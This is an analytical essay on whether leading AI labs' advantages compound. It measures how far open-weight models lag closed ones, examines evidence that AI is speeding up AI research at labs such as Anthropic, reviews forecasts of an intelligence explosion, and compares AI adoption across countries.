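New cloud companies make ownership of computing power less concentrated, but not necessarily its use. CoreWeave cites an estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen new AI cloud companies in America and Europe combined, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Every chip it buys lowers the share that the five giants own, but if it rents that chip to OpenAI, the share used by the top labs rises.

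## Measuring how far ahead the leading AI labs are

A lab that buys more compute than its rivals compounds its lead only if its models also pull further ahead. Analysts usually compare closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Estimates for 2026 put the best open models about six weeks to ten months behind closed ones, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

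### How a capability index works

No single benchmark, or standard test, stays useful for long, because once models score 95% the next one has almost no room to do better. A capability index combines many benchmarks so that analysts can compare models from different years. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how this works in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. Each model has one capability score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. In the usual form of such a model:

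**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. Software adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the expected scores to the real ones as closely as possible. This method can compare models that took different tests, because other models took both sets.

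Suppose the slope is 0.1 and two models have capabilities of 150 and 158. They should score 50% and 69% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, but 95% and 98% on one with a difficulty of 120. The same 8-point lead is obvious on the first benchmark and hard to see on the second. A gap in index points is already proportional to the difference in the logarithm of the odds of success, so there is no need to take its logarithm.

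Artificial Analysis, a testing company, chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. According to scaling01, short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the index, so a lab that concentrates on those tasks will score well.

### Why the lag rises between releases

An analyst can measure a lag from an index by taking a follower's score, finding the first day a leader scored at least as high, and counting the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3, 29 days later, Kimi was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days although neither model had changed.

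The lag of open models grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Suppose a new best open model appears every 120 days, each one 64 days behind at release. The lag climbs from 64 days to 184 between releases and averages 124. An analyst who measures on release days will report a lag of about two months, one who averages over every day will report about four, and one who measures just before a release will report about six.

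A trend is therefore meaningful only if the gaps are measured at the same point in the cycle. On release day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. There is no clear trend in these figures, which span more than two years.

Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking post on the AI company's blog, extended a line through earlier lags and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 on that day. The two sources used different Artificial Analysis indices, but the gap had clearly not closed.

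This kind of lag also doesn't reflect how far the leader has since advanced. Claude Fable 5.2 led on December 3 with a score of 368, but Kimi would still have been 93 days behind if Fable 5.2 had scored 450. A better test of compounding is how long followers take to match each new leading model. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it by November 4, so matching it took at most 148 days. Nobody can calculate this figure for Fable 5.2 until a follower matches it.

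### One model, five different lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI used its broad index to estimate an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and an average gap of 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on the same index. This is weak evidence of widening, because the second lag is well inside the first estimate's range and Epoch had changed its method from averaging across score levels to averaging across days.

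Epoch's test for catching up also favors followers. Epoch refits the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. Noisier scores make that threshold easier to reach, which shortens the measured lag. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the 2026 lag would be six months.

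Old scores can change too. GPT-5 was 10.4 points above the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 in Epoch's first set of scores and 7.8 points above it in the second. An analyst who compared the gaps across the two sets could conclude that DeepSeek was catching up, even though neither model had changed.

The choice of index can matter even more. These estimates are for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The second row is Raschka's estimate and the rest are from scaling01.

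| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on the day the weights came out | 3.1 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forecast time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

Kimi K3 did very well on coding and agent tasks but was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on hard mathematics, which helps explain why it looks closer on the first index. The ECI rows use scaling01's own preliminary score for Kimi K3 of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. Closed models first reached the low end of that range about seven months before Kimi K3 and the high end about three months before, so the uncertainty in this one score covers most of the disagreement between the methods.

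### Tests that labs can train for

A lab can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on very similar tasks, which may not improve the model much at anything else. Private benchmarks have questions that are harder to train for. In the first half of 2026, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months across nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months across eight private ones.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on both public and private programming benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 12 percentage points on the public test and 19 on the private one, but its lead was about the same on both when measured in log-odds.

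Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. CAISI judged the model about as capable as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the same model 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

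The lag also differs between skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that the newest closed models had made that April. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

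Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading models. Yet GLM-5.3 had beaten both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A lead on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is ahead in hacking overall.

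### Models that labs haven't released

Public scores leave out models that only a lab's own staff can use. If both labs' release delays are known, the lag between what they have internally is:

**internal lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay**

Anthropic's staff had access to some version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The public got access 105 days later to Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates is about as capable. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them. With a public lag of four months, delays of that size imply an internal lag of a little over seven months.

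Followers will seem to catch up if leaders hold models back for longer before releasing them. If the leader's delay grows from one month to three, the lag between the two labs' public releases shrinks by two months even though neither lab has gained on the other. Axios reports that some American labs slowed their releases in 2026 because of security risks.

Long delays between training and release aren't new, however. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, whereas Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos probably finished training. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they make it harder to attribute all recent catch-up to leading labs holding models back out of caution.

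### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

A steady lag in months means a steady gap in capability only if the leader keeps improving at the same speed. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task AI models can complete, based on the time it takes a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by 5.7 months. With that lag, the leader can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as the follower can at the slower pace, and twice as long at the faster pace.

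Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar acceleration in general capability during 2024. Open models may therefore have fallen further behind in capability while staying a few months behind in time. But a follower at a fixed time lag falls further behind in capability whenever the leader accelerates, whether or not the leader's advantage compounds.

The gap also changes when leaders and followers improve at different speeds. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the ratio of open to closed task length grows about 1.9-fold a year. Closed models start with a task length 1.74 times that of open models, so open models would catch up in about eleven months.

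If the two doubling times were swapped, closed models would pull away by 1.9-fold a year instead. Mozilla's other figures suggest that it assigned them correctly, because a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time give the reported ratio of 1.74. But scaling01 puts the doubling time for leading models on software tasks at about four months, which would mean the two groups are improving at almost the same rate. Mozilla gives no margin of error and calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", so the fit is too weak to show whether the two groups are converging or diverging.

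Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the agent era, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They say the time has halved with each era.

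The leading labs also released models more often, every 51 days in the agent era compared with every 120 days in the era before. Open models therefore fell further behind when the lag is counted in release intervals, from about 2.2 intervals for o1-preview to about 2.9 for Opus 4.5. The lag in calendar time also halves only if Opus 4.5 is the model chosen for comparison, because open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

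### How followers catch up, and what could stop them

Published research helps every lab. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* gives the example of Gated Delta Networks, a model design that appeared in late 2024, drew heavily on university research, and was in leading models by mid-2026. Published research would do less to help trailing labs catch up if the best ideas came from labs that kept them secret.

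Technical secrets also spread through lab employees. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that lab employees discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends after work. Nobody has measured how much this shortens the lag. These conversations would probably matter less if labs shared their full methods with fewer employees, or if progress depended more on data and computing systems that can't be passed on in conversation.

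In distillation, a follower sends questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that distillation probably explained a large part of the catch-up but was becoming less relevant. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Lambert concluded that distillation had contributed relatively little to that model. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Anthropic has traced distillation attempts to Chinese labs, but scaling01 notes that their extent is unknown.

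A follower can distil only a model it can access, so a lab can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it private, though it then can't sell that model. Distillation also doesn't copy the practice tasks and automatic scoring that labs use for reinforcement learning, but followers can buy some of these. Interconnects reports that American data companies sell them to Chinese labs.

Catching up is also cheaper than leading, because the follower already knows which approaches work. Moonshot says its design and training improvements made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. At that rate, a lab could match a year-old model with 40% of the original compute. Cheaper chips also help followers, but leaders benefit from both savings too.

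Labs that are behind may progress more slowly as they gain customers. Interconnects notes that Chinese labs could devote more of their compute to training because they had fewer customers to serve. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers to it.

### What a few months' lead is worth

Open models now do a lot of commercial work. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue.

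Lambert's explanation is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Customers pay high prices for those tasks until an open model can do them cheaply, and by then the closed labs have moved on to newer ones. Lambert therefore expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up". In February, Lambert thought a lag of 6 to 9 months was by far the most likely outcome, but in July, after Kimi K3, cut the estimate of the current lag to 3 to 5 months.

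A shorter lag gives closed labs less time to charge high prices, so they have less money to reinvest. This weakens the loop in which better models fund more compute. But benchmark scores may overstate this pressure. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own combination of tests, yet the company's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

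### Changes at the top

If a lead over other closed labs compounded, the top lab should hold first place for longer and by a growing margin. Epoch's scores up to May 28, 2026 show neither.

| Took first place | Lab | Model | Margin over previous best | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 0.2 points | 29 |
| August 7 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2.6 | 103 |
| November 18 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.5 | 23 |
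| December 11 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.7 | 70 |
| February 19, 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 14 |
| March 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.1 | At least 84 |

First place changed hands six times in eight months, but most of the margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If a lab has to beat the previous best by more than one point to take first place, the lead changed only twice. Google overtook OpenAI in November, and OpenAI regained the lead in February.

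Staggered releases can also change which lab ranks first, even when one lab is always ahead internally. Suppose lab A is always one month ahead of lab B internally. A releases its best model in January and B releases its best in March. B's model is as good as the one A had in February, so it beats A's January release and ranks first, even though B has never been ahead. Frequent changes at the top therefore show that the gap between the labs is small relative to the time between releases, but not that a different lab has moved ahead internally.

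Larger falls in rank are harder to explain by timing. Google had the top model in February 2026, but in July Lambert ranked its best released model seventh, behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai and Meta. Google was one of the world's largest users of AI compute at the time.

Anthropic, by contrast, gained ground. It never held first place in Epoch's scores between July 2025 and May 2026, but by December its Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving by 25 ECI points a year, against 14 for OpenAI's. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figure falls to 18, so much of its apparent advantage in speed comes from one model.

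## Testing whether AI speeds up the building of better AI

The feedback loops through revenue and user data start only when a lab releases a product, but a lab can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. Rivals have to wait until the model goes on sale. If the model speeds up the lab's researchers, they can finish the next model sooner, and that model may speed them up even more. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI systems design their own successors, recursive self-improvement.

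### Writing code faster and making progress faster

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This share is weak evidence of faster development, because Claude could write all of the code without saving any time if engineers spent as long checking it as they would have spent writing it.

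Even a large speed-up in coding has a limited effect on a whole project, because the other work takes as long as before:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)**

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that part | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1,000 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
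| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

In the first row, a project that took 100 days now takes 55, with 50 for the unchanged half and 5 for the rest. The unchanged half limits the total speedup, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software because of the same bottleneck.

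Faster research also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because some of the improvement in models comes from training them with more compute. If research and extra compute each account for half of the yearly improvement, doubling the pace of research makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

### Trials that developers no longer want to join

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tested whether AI speeds up single tasks in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

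Those tools are long out of date. In a later trial, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide AI's entire effect on speed. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total by 16%, from 110 hours to 92. If the developer leaves out the last task, the trial finds no effect. This problem gets worse as AI improves.

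Surveys avoid it but depend on people's guesses. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work by early 2026. The median answers were that they did tasks three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. AI makes it easy to build things nobody would have bothered with before, such as an attractive dashboard for a small dataset.

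Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### What the labs measure

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks this is somewhat high too. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because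 the company counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to calculate how much research must have sped up if researchers produce eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that people now do more projects that need a lot of code, or that much of the new code is worth less. Assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code the most, Kwa estimates a gain per researcher of 2.3 to 2.7 times (METR, 2026). The gain would be lower if AI writes much longer programs than people do for the same job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

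At OpenAI, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure AI use, not output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such figures.

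OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). People still have to do or redo the failed tasks, which limits the overall gain.

A fixed test gives a fairer comparison over time. With each release, Anthropic asks its model to speed up the same kind of code, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the test specifies exactly what to improve, so it leaves out the part of a researcher's job that involves deciding what is worth improving.

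Anthropic tested that kind of judgement on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This comparison favoured the models because it used only moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

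### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of overall progress. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

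Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the new pace of model improvement was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own private estimate in August was just below two, though the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low.

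METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80% is therefore a judgement, unlike the 1.9, which is a measurement with known uncertainty.

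New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models. METR's baseline already includes the first year of reasoning models, so these models can't easily account for the whole change, but a newer training method could.

Counting unreleased models is right in principle, but it can also distort the estimate if they are dated differently from released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Suppose a lab always releases its models three months after its staff start using them. An analyst who dated old models by release and the newest by first internal use would count a year of progress as nine months' and wrongly find a 1.33-fold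 acceleration.

### When progress sustains itself

AI could double the pace of AI research once and then speed it up no further. The speed-up keeps growing by itself only if better software enables enough extra research to produce each improvement in less time than the last.

Researchers measure this with a number usually called r: how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a lab gets from the same chips. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before:

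**time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)**

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 32 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 25 days |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a rapid explosion to near-stagnation. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Software has some maximum efficiency, so even an r well above 1 must eventually fall.

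The main objection is that AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. In the past, labs added researchers and compute together, so an estimate of r may credit researchers with gains that came from compute. If efficiency doubled 1.2 times while the research workforce doubled, but half of that gain came from extra experiments on new chips, r for research labour alone is only 0.6.

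In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four labs from 2014 to 2024 to test whether AI researchers could speed up AI development without more compute. In one version of their model, researchers could largely replace compute. In another, which accounted for experiments growing with the largest models, researchers and compute were useful only together, so a million AI researchers would be limited mainly by the supply of chips. Both versions use the same data, so whether compute is a bottleneck depends on how large a useful experiment has to be.

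Better researchers can partly get around a shortage of chips by choosing more informative experiments or testing ideas on small models, but small tests can mislead. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety on which two human researchers had closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of the gap, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

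### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts after METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is roughly METR's 80% applied to the extra 0.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

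They then asked when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
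| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending workers' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The strongest point for this forecast is that several of the methods still mostly point to 2027 even though they assume AI won't accelerate progress any further. But the methods are less independent than they look, because they draw heavily on one company's data. If METR's 80% figure is much too high, several of the dates will shift together.

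The last method shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) proposed measuring how quickly the gain from AI doubles, where the gain is the speed-up minus 1. In METR's survey, the median worker reported a gain of 0.3 for March 2025 and 1.0 for March 2026, so the gain doubled about every seven months. Extending that curve gives a speed-up of 4.3 by March 2027, whereas the workers expected 2.5.

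The group's record doesn't settle the matter, because its scenario was too fast and its August model now looks too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%.

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, makes a similar forecast based on mathematics, where AI went from failing school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. AI still seems weak at inventing new fields of mathematics, but Patel argues that this matters less for AI research, because a lab can use a training method without a theory of why it works. Many past advances combined existing ideas, and persistent models with broad knowledge are good at that. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" over 26% of the company's AI research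 and development work, up from under 1% in February.

Checking a proof takes little time or compute, though, while checking a training method can take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel also concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that today's models learn poorly on the job, which makes them less productive than one would expect from their test scores.

Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the Stockfish estimate, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that this isn't a huge difference. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store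 within a year, so his slower forecast doesn't assume that AI progress will stall.

The argument for a longer wait is that intelligence is one input among many. In the April 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to horsepower, which mattered in the Industrial Revolution alongside changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. The review bottleneck at Anthropic fits this view on a small scale. The argument is strongest for the whole economy and weaker for a lab, which can reorganise itself much faster than a country can. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

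### Faster for everyone or faster for the leader

If every lab has equally good research tools, they all speed up and the lag between them needn't change. The leader gains only from having better ones:

**leader's extra pace = speed-up from its own tools − speed-up from its rivals' tools**

In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. If the speed-up rose steadily, a rival whose tools were three months behind in November had a 1.45-fold speed-up. If this difference lasted a year, the leader would gain on the rival by the amount of progress that takes three months without AI's speed-up.

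That would widen the gap, but if the extra pace stays at 0.25, it is an outside push (b in the gap equation). The lead compounds only if a larger lead also widens the difference in tools. This could happen if a lab that is further ahead can keep its models private for longer. But private models bring in no revenue, so a lab with a close rival has good reason to release them.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public could use a comparable model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests that publicly available models are also getting better at research. OpenAI and Anthropic each have strong models of their own, so using AI to build better AI seems more likely to widen their lead over smaller labs than the gap between them.

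Smaller labs may be unable to afford enough AI use even when they have access to the same models. At $7,000 a day per researcher, agents for 100 researchers would cost $175 million over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A lab with more revenue and compute can therefore get more research out of a model that everyone can buy.

Know-how could matter as much as access to AI. The startups with identical AI tools earned more once they learned where to use them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that information is as useful to competitors as Anthropic fears, keeping it secret helps Anthropic keep its lead.

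METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may be accelerating more than its rivals, but METR offers two other explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The two figures therefore can't establish that the gap between labs is widening.

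A better test would use the dates when private models become public. If private access matters, the leader should extend its lead after its staff get a new model, and rivals should speed up once they can buy it. Training takes months, so the effect would appear late, and a researcher would need several releases with private periods of different lengths. The labs would have to disclose when their staff first used each model.

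A rival could also steal the leader's tools before their release. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. The rival would still need enough chips to run many AI researchers and test their ideas.

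## Comparing states by adoption, computing power and model capability

A state that stole a leading lab's models would still need chips to run them, and would gain little economically unless its firms and workers used them. States can rank very differently on models, chips and adoption. The United States leads in frontier models and AI infrastructure, yet Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* ranked it 24th by share of working-age people using AI in the second half of 2025, at 28.3%. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* ranks it 21st in the first quarter of 2026, at 31.3%, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

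The rankings differ because a few companies can build a country's models and data centres, while adoption depends on millions of workers and managers, who can pay to use models made abroad. A state's lead in models therefore doesn't automatically give its firms a lead in using them. This weakens the loop in which a state's AI raises its output and the extra output pays for more AI.

### Adoption in America and Europe

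Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and again in early 2026. In the second survey, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers, with national rates in Europe ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

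Part of the gap exists because Americans do different jobs from Europeans. Bick and colleagues calculated how far American adoption would fall if the United States had each European country's mix of workers and firms. Differences in this mix account for about 55% of the average gap of 10.9 percentage points, and industry, occupation and firm size matter about twice as much as age, education and sex. The mix explains all of Sweden's gap but none of Britain's.

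Much of the rest of the gap depends on whether employers encourage AI use. Among workers whose employer gave them neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not. With encouragement included, the calculation accounts for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries. Firms that reward good performance encourage AI use more often. In the United States, 42% of employees get both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

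Encouragement may partly be a result of adoption, since managers have little reason to promote AI for jobs where it is useless. But if management explains much of the gap, the American lead looks more persistent than compounding. Economists had already found that better management helped American firms gain more from computers in the 1990s and 2000s, so this advantage predates AI and is an outside cause of adoption. European managers could also start encouraging AI much sooner than their countries could change their mix of industries.

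### Are the early leaders pulling away?

Between 2021 and 2025, the share of firms using AI in the European Union rose from 8% to 20%, while the standard deviation across European countries rose from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points. Bick and colleagues conclude that the early leaders are pulling further ahead. The table compares a country at the EU average with a country one standard deviation above it.

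| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average country | 8% | 20% |
| Leading country | 12.9% | 30% |
| Difference | 4.9 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.53 | 0.54 |

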